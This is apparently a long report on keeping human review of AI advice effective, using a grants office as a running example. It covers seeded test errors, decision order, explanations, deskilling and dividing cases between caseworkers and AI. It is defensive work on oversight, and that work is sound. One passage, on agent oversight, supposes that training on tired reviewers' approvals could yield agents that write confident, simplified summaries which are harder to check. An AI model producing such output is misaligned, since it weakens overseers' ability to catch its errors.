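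The course still seems to have worked. In the paper's signal detection analysis, which averages the two groups properly, d′ rose by 0.36, with only a small and statistically insignificant shift towards calling images fake. That is a better result than some earlier courses produced. One that Kamali and colleagues describe raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. However, every analyst took the course between the two tests, so practice on the first 40 images may account for some of the gain, and a control course would have shown how much.

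The analysts took their second test on the same day, so it is weak evidence of how they will judge images in the spring. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites research in which resistance to misinformation weakened after about 13 days without a reminder. In a randomised trial reported in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, a five-day game made people better at recognising misinformation, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up. The grants office should therefore test both groups again after about three months, with new claims. If it gives the monthly refreshers to a random half of the trained caseworkers, the same test will show whether the refreshers are worth the time.

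The office should test caseworkers again after the next update to the AI. The test should include many claims that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, because the old rules could now mislead trained caseworkers on these claims. The office can compare them with untrained colleagues only if it leaves some caseworkers untrained until then. If the course works, those colleagues would go without its benefit, so the office may prefer to train everybody after the three-month test and give up the comparison.

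### How many claims the trial needs

Suppose the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in how often caseworkers keep their own right answer, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of relevant decisions needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A decision is relevant only if the caseworker was right at first and the AI was wrong. This happens on 12% of claims, so each group has to decide about 2,400 claims. On about 408 of those, the AI will be right and the caseworker wrong at first. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often caseworkers accept correct advice takes about 384 such claims, so 408 is enough.

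Measuring only total accuracy would not be enough. The office would need nearly 19,000 claims per group to detect that the warnings course had lowered the score from 866 to 856. With 2,400 per group, it would probably conclude that the course made no difference, even though the course had two large effects in opposite directions.

The formula treats every decision as independent, but a caseworker who is stubborn about one claim will tend to be stubborn about others. If each caseworker decides 100 claims, about 12 of the decisions will be relevant. If 5% of the variation in those decisions comes from lasting differences between caseworkers, the office has to multiply its sample by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.55. Each group then needs 450 relevant decisions, which requires 3,750 claims and 38 caseworkers. Randomising whole teams instead of individual caseworkers increases the sample further,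 because members of a team tend to resemble one another.

Many offices don't have 76 caseworkers. They can run the trial jointly with other offices, or accept that they will detect only a large effect. Detecting a rise from 70% to 90% takes about 59 relevant decisions per group, or 490 claims before allowing for repeated decisions by the same person. A small office shouldn't test ten people, find no significant difference and announce that the course failed.

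### Seeded errors

The AI would be right on most of those 2,400 claims, so the office could use *seeded errors*, which are recommendations it knows are wrong and mixes with real ones to test whether reviewers catch them. If caseworkers still write down their own answer first, and 80% of those first answers on the seeded claims are right, 363 seeded errors will yield the 290 relevant decisions. Seeding can also continue after the trial as a permanent check, which needs no new audits because the office already knows the answers.

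Airports have done this for many years. *Threat image projection* is software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the fake image. The grants office needs the same safeguard. As soon as a caseworker decides a seeded claim, the software should reveal the error, show the AI's real recommendation and ask for a new decision, so that no family loses its rent money because of a test.

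In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners. They compared these with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also did better in the covert tests. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for inserted images, so a 90% score on inserted images doesn't mean that a screener will catch 90% of real threats.

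Ranking individuals takes a lot of seeded errors. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that scores reached a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups, after about 100 inserted images per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend before a score has consequences for anyone, took an average of 214. If the grants office's scores behaved similarly, scores based on 12 seeded errors per caseworker would have a reliability of about 0.22. With errors seeded into 2% of claims, a caseworker would have to review 5,000 claims to meet 100 seeded errors.

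Scores at the airport rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. Scores may also be too high because some images look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect was small: the paper estimates that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7% without these misaligned items. An office can largely avoid this problem by seeding real errors that its AI made on old claims, along with the AI's own explanations, instead of inventing errors.

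### Whether seeding changes behaviour

Seeding may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that had not, though official performance data are secret, which makes this hard to check. In their own laboratory experiments, students searched for rare letters among similar ones. Inserting trials known to contain a target improved detection, but mainly of targets like the inserted ones. In one experiment, detection of the letter that appeared in 80% of the inserted trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the letter in the other 20% rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. If the office seeds only misread payslips, its caseworkers may get better at spotting misread payslips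 but not other errors.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that seeding such test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Seeding should therefore be weighed against other uses of the same staff time.

The main objection to testing people with many seeded errors is that they behave differently when errors are unusually common, so the test doesn't measure how they do everyday work. There is good evidence for this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare than when about half the images contained one. Their criterion, or threshold for reporting a target, shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, although small studies reported the largest shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Their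 ability to distinguish images with a target from those without did not reliably change. The shift in criterion was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right.

Accepting advice isn't the same as searching an image, but a test in which half the recommendations are wrong would probably make caseworkers more suspicious than they are in ordinary work. Similarly, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites a trial in which the game raised people's trust in true headlines when half the headlines were true, but not when most were false. The results for d′ are therefore more likely to carry over to ordinary work than the results for c. The comparison between the two groups is still fair because both face the same mix, but accuracy on the test isn't a good estimate of the office's everyday accuracy.

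How much this matters depends on how accurate the AI is. Seeding errors into 2% of the grants office's claims would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 15% to 16.7%, which caseworkers would hardly notice. With an AI that is wrong on 1% of claims, the same seeding would triple the error rate to about 3%. Seeding so few errors is slow, since it takes about 18,000 claims to collect 363 seeded errors, so it suits continuous monitoring better than a quick trial. For the trial, the office could double the share of wrong recommendations to 30%, which would halve the claims needed per group, from 2,400 to about 1,200.

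Tests can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who see threats only in images inserted by the testing system may assume a bag is safe once they learn that nothing was inserted. A caseworker who learns that an odd recommendation was not an error planted as a test could make the same mistake and approve it.

Seeded errors also can't show whether caseworkers accept the AI's advice when it is right, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every error. The airport study had this gap because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rightly stopped many of them for reasons such as oversized liquids. The grants office can fill the gap by also reinserting old claims on which the AI was right and most caseworkers were wrong.

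### Checking a supplier's claims

Before paying for a course, a buyer should put these questions to the supplier.

- **What did you measure?** Right decisions on cases with known answers are good evidence. Satisfaction, quiz scores, trust ratings and the number of documents people opened are not.
- **What happened to right advice?** A supplier who reports only a fall in wrong acceptances may be selling suspicion.
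- **Who was the comparison group?** Look for random assignment, and find out what the other group did while the trained group took the course.
- **Were the test cases new and equally hard?** If the cases before and after the course differed, half the participants should have had them in the opposite order.
- **How often was the AI wrong in the test?** If it was wrong half the time and yours is wrong 15% of the time, ask for the results recalculated at 15%.
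- **Who took part, and with which AI?** Online volunteers using a simulated system are weak evidence about experienced staff using a real one.
- **How many people and relevant decisions were there?** Thousands of answers may contain only a few hundred in which the person was right and the AI wrong, and a handful of people may have given most of them.
- **When was the last test?** A result from the same afternoon doesn't justify an annual licence, and a result from before the last model update may no longer apply.
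- **How many people dropped out?** The analysis should include everyone whom the lottery assigned to the course, as far as possible.
- **May we see the counts?** The buyer needs the number of times people accepted and rejected right advice, and the same for wrong advice, among cases where they first disagreed with the AI. With those four numbers and its own audit, an office can work out whether the course would have taken it from 866 to 895 or to 856.

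## Changing the procedure and keeping skills in use

A 20-hour course on AI did not stop physicians in Pakistan from following ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses. Some people conclude from results like this that an office should worry less about training and more about the order of the work, the time staff have and the information they see. In *Bias in the Loop*, an article on fraud detection in US federal agencies, Ugale (2026) similarly argues that people under pressure predictably rely too heavily on an AI's risk score, and that agencies should therefore treat this as a design problem.

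That may be right, but nobody seems to have compared a training course with a change in procedure on the same task. The evidence for some procedural changes is no better than the evidence for training, so an office has to judge each change separately.

### Recording a view first

The grants office could have caseworkers write down their own answer on every claim before they see the AI's, not just in the two-step test. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether the order matters. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a wider range of skin diseases. Everyone judged 12 images with an AI that was wrong on two or three of them. Some gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, while the rest saw the AI's first and then reconsidered with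 it hidden.

The order made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the final answers, but it did seem to affect how many people were *deferential*, which the researchers defined as being right only on images that the AI also got right. Seeing the advice first raised that share by 8.4 percentage points among the public, though this increase could be chance, and by 19 points among doctors who also saw a written explanation from a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, presents this as a warning that even clinicians need to think for themselves first.

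The 19-point difference among doctors is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers spread the 153 doctors over eight versions of the experiment, so the difference amounts to about four people. The definition of deferential is also crude, because it would usually include a doctor who ignored the AI completely. Doctors working alone put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so such a doctor would have about a three in four chance of missing the diagnosis on every image the AI got wrong.

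There are better reasons to record a view first. Doing so takes about a minute and shows the office which claims are in dispute. It also makes people take a position, which the analysts in the Anthropic trial had often not done by the time the agent announced its preference. If people cling to their first answers, the office will see them switch to correct advice less often.

### Pauses, reasons and the opposing case

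*Cognitive forcing functions* are steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think it through. Examples from medicine and aviation include checklists, compulsory time-outs and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such steps reduced over-reliance on an AI more than explanations did. But people did not perform best with the designs they liked and trusted, and the steps mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests similar steps in AI-assisted writing and warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

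A pause also does little to help someone who doesn't know the answer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does. Sometimes people need to be less sceptical of the AI. In one trial Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Making those physicians stop and doubt the AI would probably not have helped.

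The grants office can save time by requiring a pause only when the caseworker and the AI disagree. If writing a reason takes four minutes, writing one for all 1,000 claims takes 67 hours, while writing one for only the 290 disagreements takes 19. The other 710 claims, where the caseworker and the AI agree, contain only 30 errors. Caseworkers should have to give a reason whether they keep their own answer or switch to the AI's, so that neither choice is easier.

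For hardship-fund claims, the caseworker could ask the AI for the strongest arguments for judging income over three months and over twelve. No trial described here tests this directly. The office could repeat its experiment with the AI's lean and see whether the lean has less effect when caseworkers read both arguments. Asking for both sides would be a poor routine for ordinary claims, since a language model can write a persuasive argument for paying somebody whose income is plainly over the limit.

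### Why explanations are not a dependable remedy

Suppliers often offer explanations to protect against over-reliance. If the software lists the facts behind a recommendation, the caseworker should be able to see when it has gone wrong. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that it was right on only half the cars. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate.

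People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. People with either attitude switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. But among people with similar levels of trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often. Understanding an AI may therefore help people avoid the mistake, even though the trust that comes with understanding makes it more likely.

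The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, not how transparent they found the AI or how much they trusted it. They asked about transparency and trust after the task, so links involving either may not be causal. The paper's correlations imply that, over the 12 cars, people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more wrong switches than people who did not, and hardly any more right ones. The difference in wrong switches could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little sign that explanations prevent over-reliance, and only weak evidence that they cause it.

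Explanations did help in the skin study, though partly by making people defer to the AI more. The table shows how many percentage points the public's accuracy changed after they saw the AI's advice.

| What the AI showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

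Written explanations gave better results because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images. If the effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, explanations would stop helping once it was right on fewer than about 58% of images. Matschak and colleagues had set their AI's accuracy to 50%. Even with the more accurate AI, members of the public averaged 76% after seeing its advice, and would have scored 83% by copying it every time.

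The doctors benefited in a different way, in that their confidence became a much better guide to whether they were right when they had written explanations (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), even when the AI was wrong. An experienced caseworker who gained the same benefit would know better when to fetch a colleague. The doctors' accuracy rose by 18 points with written explanations and by 26 with the prediction alone. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without explanations, but the difference could be due to chance.

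The doctors also seemed to resist wrong advice, but they had few right answers that it could have changed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports another favourable result, for explanations that resemble a dermatologist's own.

An agent's explanation is often a long log of its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people checking such a log missed small errors that mattered. Displays focused on the steps gave useful context, but people could also use them to justify relying too much on the agent.

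### New evidence and the time to use it

Unlike a pause or an explanation, a telephone call to the claimant's employer can add a fact that the AI lacked. Suppose a call takes ten minutes and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the caseworker and the AI thought. If caseworkers call and follow the answer in the 290 cases where they disagree with the AI, they will get 261 right, and the office's total of right decisions will rise from 866 to 941. The calls will take about 48 hours, or about 39 minutes for each extra right decision.

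Calling about the other 710 claims would take 118 hours and could do harm. If caseworkers followed the result of every call, they would correct 27 of the 30 shared errors but overturn 68 right decisions. The check also has to use new evidence. Checking a tax record that the AI has already read will tend to produce the same answer as the AI, and the total will move towards 850.

The calls would also take time away from reading files. If the office has 200 staff hours for 1,000 claims, caseworkers have 12 minutes for each. Adding the calls without adding staff would leave about nine minutes to read each file. To keep the 12 minutes, the office would have to cut its caseload to about 805 claims, and roughly one claimant in five would wait longer.

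Overloaded people follow wrong advice more readily, but there is no established figure for a safe caseload. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. This could mean that people have stopped reading, or that they have got quicker with practice. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to suit the measure. Caseworkers who know that their manager tracks review times can easily leave a file open while they do something else.

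### Losing skills through disuse

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem that grows as automation improves. An automated system takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, hard cases it can't handle. But people keep their skills by doing routine work, so they are out of practice when they need those skills most. A caseworker who hasn't added up a bank statement for two years will be slow and unsure when the AI can't read the scan.

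The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, the centres turned the software on or off according to the date of the examination. In examinations without AI, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

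*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Its detection rates are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish rates.

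| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish study was observational, and more than the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended a screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. If busier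 doctors looked more quickly, workload could explain some of the fall.

Detection was also lower with the software on than it had been before the software arrived. That difference could be due to chance, but it is another hint that something besides skill had changed. It seems unlikely that doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience would forget how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, extra practice might not help much, because the problem would be attention.

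The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill, but the study doesn't rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had months of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues also measured skill after taking the software away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days when their skill was measured, so any loss may be temporary.

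Other studies are more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes research by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, and doctors who were already good at it improved. That study covered one centre, and some of its researchers had developed the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but nobody has shown how large it is or how long it lasts.

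### Practising without the AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, but no study has established how often. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still worked without it in 47% of examinations. If they lost skill anyway, an afternoon of practice a month is unlikely to be enough. If their decline was due to workload or inattention instead, we can't tell from their results how much practice people need.

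Recording a view first gives the grants office's caseworkers some practice on every claim, but they may not try as hard if they know the AI's answer is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The office could therefore withhold the AI's answer on a random tenth of claims, and tell caseworkers which ones only after they have recorded their views.

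Caseworkers get 800 of 1,000 claims right alone and 866 with the AI, so every 100 claims they decide alone will add six or seven wrong decisions. Claimants shouldn't be harmed for the sake of staff practice, so the office can compare these decisions with the AI's answers before they take effect and send the 29 or so disagreements to a colleague. Staff can also practise on old audited claims, which takes time but doesn't put anyone's rent at risk.

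These unassisted decisions will also show whether skill is declining, but only after many claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 74%, about the size of the Polish one, the office needs roughly 770 unassisted claims from each of the two periods it compares. If caseworkers decide one claim in ten unassisted, that takes 7,700 claims in each period. One in ten is only a starting point, and caseworkers should practise most on the work they would have to take over at short notice if the AI failed.

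### Whether agents wear out the people who oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument by claiming that overseeing an AI agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. Overseers have to keep track of the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee what could go wrong. They get tired and start approving requests without close attention. They also do less of the underlying work, so they become worse at noticing mistakes.

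The paper adds that this could affect the agents themselves. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired people approve anything that reads smoothly, training on those approvals could produce agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which are even harder to check, even if nobody intends it.

Their proposed remedies include strictly limiting what an agent may do without permission and letting it finish a block of work so that a person can review all the changes together. They also suggest giving overseers breaks, rotating them between assisted and unassisted work, and barring people from giving approvals they would benefit from.

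One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge a page, while someone using an agent has to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are fair points, but some of their evidence of harm is weak, including users' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Brain activity during a task doesn't show whether someone will later miss an error. The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed.

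Results could also improve even if overseers get worse at their job. In the Anthropic trial, analyses done with an agent had far fewer serious flaws than those done without AI. If the agent was the cause, an organisation might reasonably accept some loss of vigilance, provided somebody can still cope when the agent fails badly. The effect on training is a conjecture, and it depends on what developers reward. Some remedies may also conflict, since asking people to explain each approval gives tired people more to do.

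The grants office can test part of the argument by planting known errors early and late in the working day. If caseworkers catch 70% of them in the first hour and 50% in the last, shorter review sessions are worth trying. The office would need about 90 planted errors from each of those hours to detect a drop of that size reliably.

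## Deciding which cases go to a person, an AI or both

Caseworkers at the grants office have so far looked at every claim, including those the AI nearly always gets right. The office could instead use *selective automation*, letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to people. It would group claims by something it knows before anyone decides, such as the AI's confidence label. It would also need to know how often the AI and the caseworkers are right in each group. It would then give each group to whichever is more accurate on it.

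The AI labelled 600 of the office's test claims "confident" and 400 "unsure". The table assumes that caseworkers alone are right on 80% of the claims in each group. It also assumes that, with advice, they switch and hold firm at the same rates as in the two-step test (60% and 70%).

| Right decisions | Confident (600) | Unsure (400) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 570 | 280 | 850 |
| Caseworkers alone | 480 | 320 | 800 |
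| Caseworkers with the AI's advice | 541 | 325 | 866 |
| AI takes confident claims, caseworkers alone take the rest | 570 | 320 | 890 |
| AI takes confident claims, caseworkers with advice take the rest | 570 | 325 | 895 |

Dividing the claims between the AI and caseworkers gives 890 right decisions, 24 more than the 866 the office gets when caseworkers review every claim with advice. Compared with the AI alone, caseworkers reviewing everything get 45 more decisions right on the claims where the AI is unsure, but 29 fewer on those where it is confident. Showing caseworkers the advice on the unsure claims adds only about five right decisions.

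The result depends heavily on caseworkers being as accurate on the unsure claims as on the confident ones. If they were right on 90% of the confident claims and 65% of the unsure ones, they would still get 800 right in total, but the AI would be more accurate on both groups. Dividing the claims would then give 570 + 260 = 830 correct decisions, 20 fewer than letting the AI decide everything. Sending the unsure claims to a person therefore helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on those claims.

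### When a second look makes things worse

Managers may want a caseworker to glance at the confident decisions too. Suppose the reviewers overturn 40 of the 600, of which 10 were wrong and 30 were right. The office's total number of right decisions then falls by 20, from 890 to 870.

These reviewers overturned a third of the AI's errors and only about 5% of its right decisions, so they were about six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. But the confident group contains 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so they would have to be 19 times as likely just to correct as many errors as they introduced. On the unsure claims, where the AI makes 2.3 right decisions for every wrong one, the same reviewers would correct 40 errors and introduce about 15.

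The office should rely on its auditors' random checks, not on a quick second look, to find out whether the AI is still right about 95% of its confident claims.

### When the AI catches up

Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy on the 400 unsure claims to 85%, so that it gets 340 of them right. The AI alone would then get 910 claims right in total, and giving those 400 to unaided caseworkers would bring the total back down to 890.

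If caseworkers used the improved advice as they used the earlier advice, they would get about 346 of the 400 claims right, six more than the AI. At 12 minutes a claim, this would take them 80 hours, or about 13 hours for each extra right decision. A gain of six in a test of 400 claims is also too small to distinguish from luck.

People may still be better on some groups of claims even when the AI is better on average. In the audited claims where a relative pays the rent, caseworkers were right on 50 out of 60 and the AI on 35. If all 60 are among the unsure claims and the update hasn't improved the AI's record on them, sending only those 60 to caseworkers would give 925 right decisions. The office should look for such groups before it takes people off the 400 claims.

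### Counting the cost of errors and of people's time

Accuracy counts a wrong refusal and a wrong payment equally. Suppose the AI's 60 remaining errors on the unsure claims are 40 wrong refusals and 20 wrong payments, while the caseworkers' 80 errors are 20 wrong refusals and 60 wrong payments. If the office considers a wrong refusal as harmful as four wrong payments, the AI's errors are equivalent to 180 wrong payments and the caseworkers' to 140, so the caseworkers do less harm even though they make more mistakes.

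Before handing the claims to people, the office should try changing the AI's threshold. If a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong payment, and the AI is calibrated, the office should pay whenever the claimant has more than a 20% chance of being eligible. At exactly 20%, refusing and paying have the same expected harm (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). With this threshold, the AI would make more errors in total but fewer wrong refusals. The office could also automate only payments and send every proposed refusal to a person. No audit can supply the ratio of harms, so the head of the office has to choose it.

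A person is worth involving if the increase in the chance of a right decision, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the person's time. With the original AI, caseworkers spend 80 hours on the 400 claims it is unsure about and get 40 more right than it would, so each extra right decision takes two hours.

Letting the AI decide the 600 claims it is confident about also frees 120 of the office's 200 staff hours. Caseworkers could spend 25 of those hours telephoning employers about the 152 claims on which the AI is unsure and they disagree with it. If the calls give the right answer 90% of the time, the total number of right decisions rises to about 931. Reading all 1,000 files and calling about every disagreement would produce 941 right decisions, but would take 248 hours instead of 105. Each of the ten extra right decisions would take about 14 more staff hours, while other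 claimants waited.

### Measuring where people beat the AI

Two labels give only a rough picture of where people do better. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a finer version of the same comparison and tested it on fact-checking.

Their method starts with an AI that gives a calibrated probability, *x*, that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly. The AI should decide alone wherever *V*(*x*) is lower than the AI's chance of being right, and people should decide the rest. *V* includes the effects of people distrusting the AI, overrating themselves or no longer trying, so the designer doesn't need to know which of these makes them do badly.

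To estimate *V*, the researchers recruited 1,501 members of the US public in July 2024 and showed each 30 statements from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. Each statement came with a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web, earned a bonus for right answers and saw the correct answer each time. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to people's accuracy across the range of probabilities.

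The participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have achieved alone, but the effect of involving people varied with the probability the AI gave. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right on 62% of statements. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI would have done alone. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring says that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it put the probability at 95%. The main cause was overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves, whereas experts in the radiology experiment had mostly given the AI too little weight.

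In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new participants. They had predicted the accuracy of each from the first group's results.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
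| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The close match means less for the two policies with automation, because the researchers used the same calculation of the AI's accuracy on the statements it decided in both the prediction and the result. People judged fewer than half of the statements under those policies, so an error in predicting people's accuracy had less effect on the total.

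When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest gave them little information and added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A statistical formula that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities did hardly better, at 75.3%. Leaving the confident cases to the AI did save people considerable time. Averaged over all statements, they spent 45 seconds on each when they decided everything with the AI's help, 20 seconds when they decided only the uncertain ones with help, and 16 seconds when they decided the uncertain ones without help.

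An office whose staff ignore a confident AI might be tempted to exaggerate its confidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people believed the inflated figures. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated figures.

### What the method assumes

The method needs a calibrated AI and enough cases with a known right answer. It also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Under this assumption, if the AI reports 70% for a group of cases, people would be equally accurate whether its own estimate was 70% for every case or 50% for half of them and 90% for the other half.

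This was not quite true in the experiment. People working without the AI did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. The difference was small partly because people's judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's. A caseworker and an AI that read the same file may share many more errors, so the grants office should measure how well unaided caseworkers do on unsure claims instead of inferring it from claims where they had advice.

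The method allows for people changing their behaviour when the mix of cases changes. If the AI handles all the claims that should obviously be paid, a larger share of the remaining claims will be ineligible, and caseworkers who know this should adjust their decisions. For a policy where the AI handled only the statements it classified as true, the method predicted that people would be right on 65.3% of the rest, compared with 61.2% if they judged those statements as they had before. This is a good reason to tell caseworkers which claims the AI has already handled.

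The participants were members of the public checking facts from Wikipedia, so the cut-offs of 33% and 69% don't apply to caseworkers. The grants office has to estimate its own curve, and its two-step test already provides a rough one. Caseworkers who see the AI's advice are right on 90% of the claims the AI is confident about and 81% of those it is unsure about, compared with 95% and 70% for the AI.

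### The same calculation with a stronger AI

Because *V* describes people, the researchers could reuse the curve with a different AI without recruiting anyone new. They did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, using 5,000 of the statements.

| Estimated result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
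| Best division between the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under that division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best division of cases between people and the AI raised accuracy by more than two points over full automation with GPT-4o, but by less than half a point with GPT-5.6 Sol. People still decided roughly one in seven statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of these were close to the cut-off, where people and the AI were almost equally accurate. Having people review every statement would have lowered accuracy by more than three points.

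Even the small remaining gain may be overstated. People had an advantage over GPT-4o because they could search the web and it could not, but GPT-5.6 Sol can read the same pages they do. The model's true accuracy is also probably higher than 86.4%, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so on a task like this people may now add nothing to average accuracy.

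That doesn't settle the question for the grants office, because its cases, unlike Wikipedia statements, can involve circumstances that only a caseworker has heard about. The office may also have legal or moral reasons to keep a person involved, regardless of accuracy.

### Facts the AI doesn't have

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic exception in 1954. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula, because the broken leg settles the question and the formula doesn't account for it.

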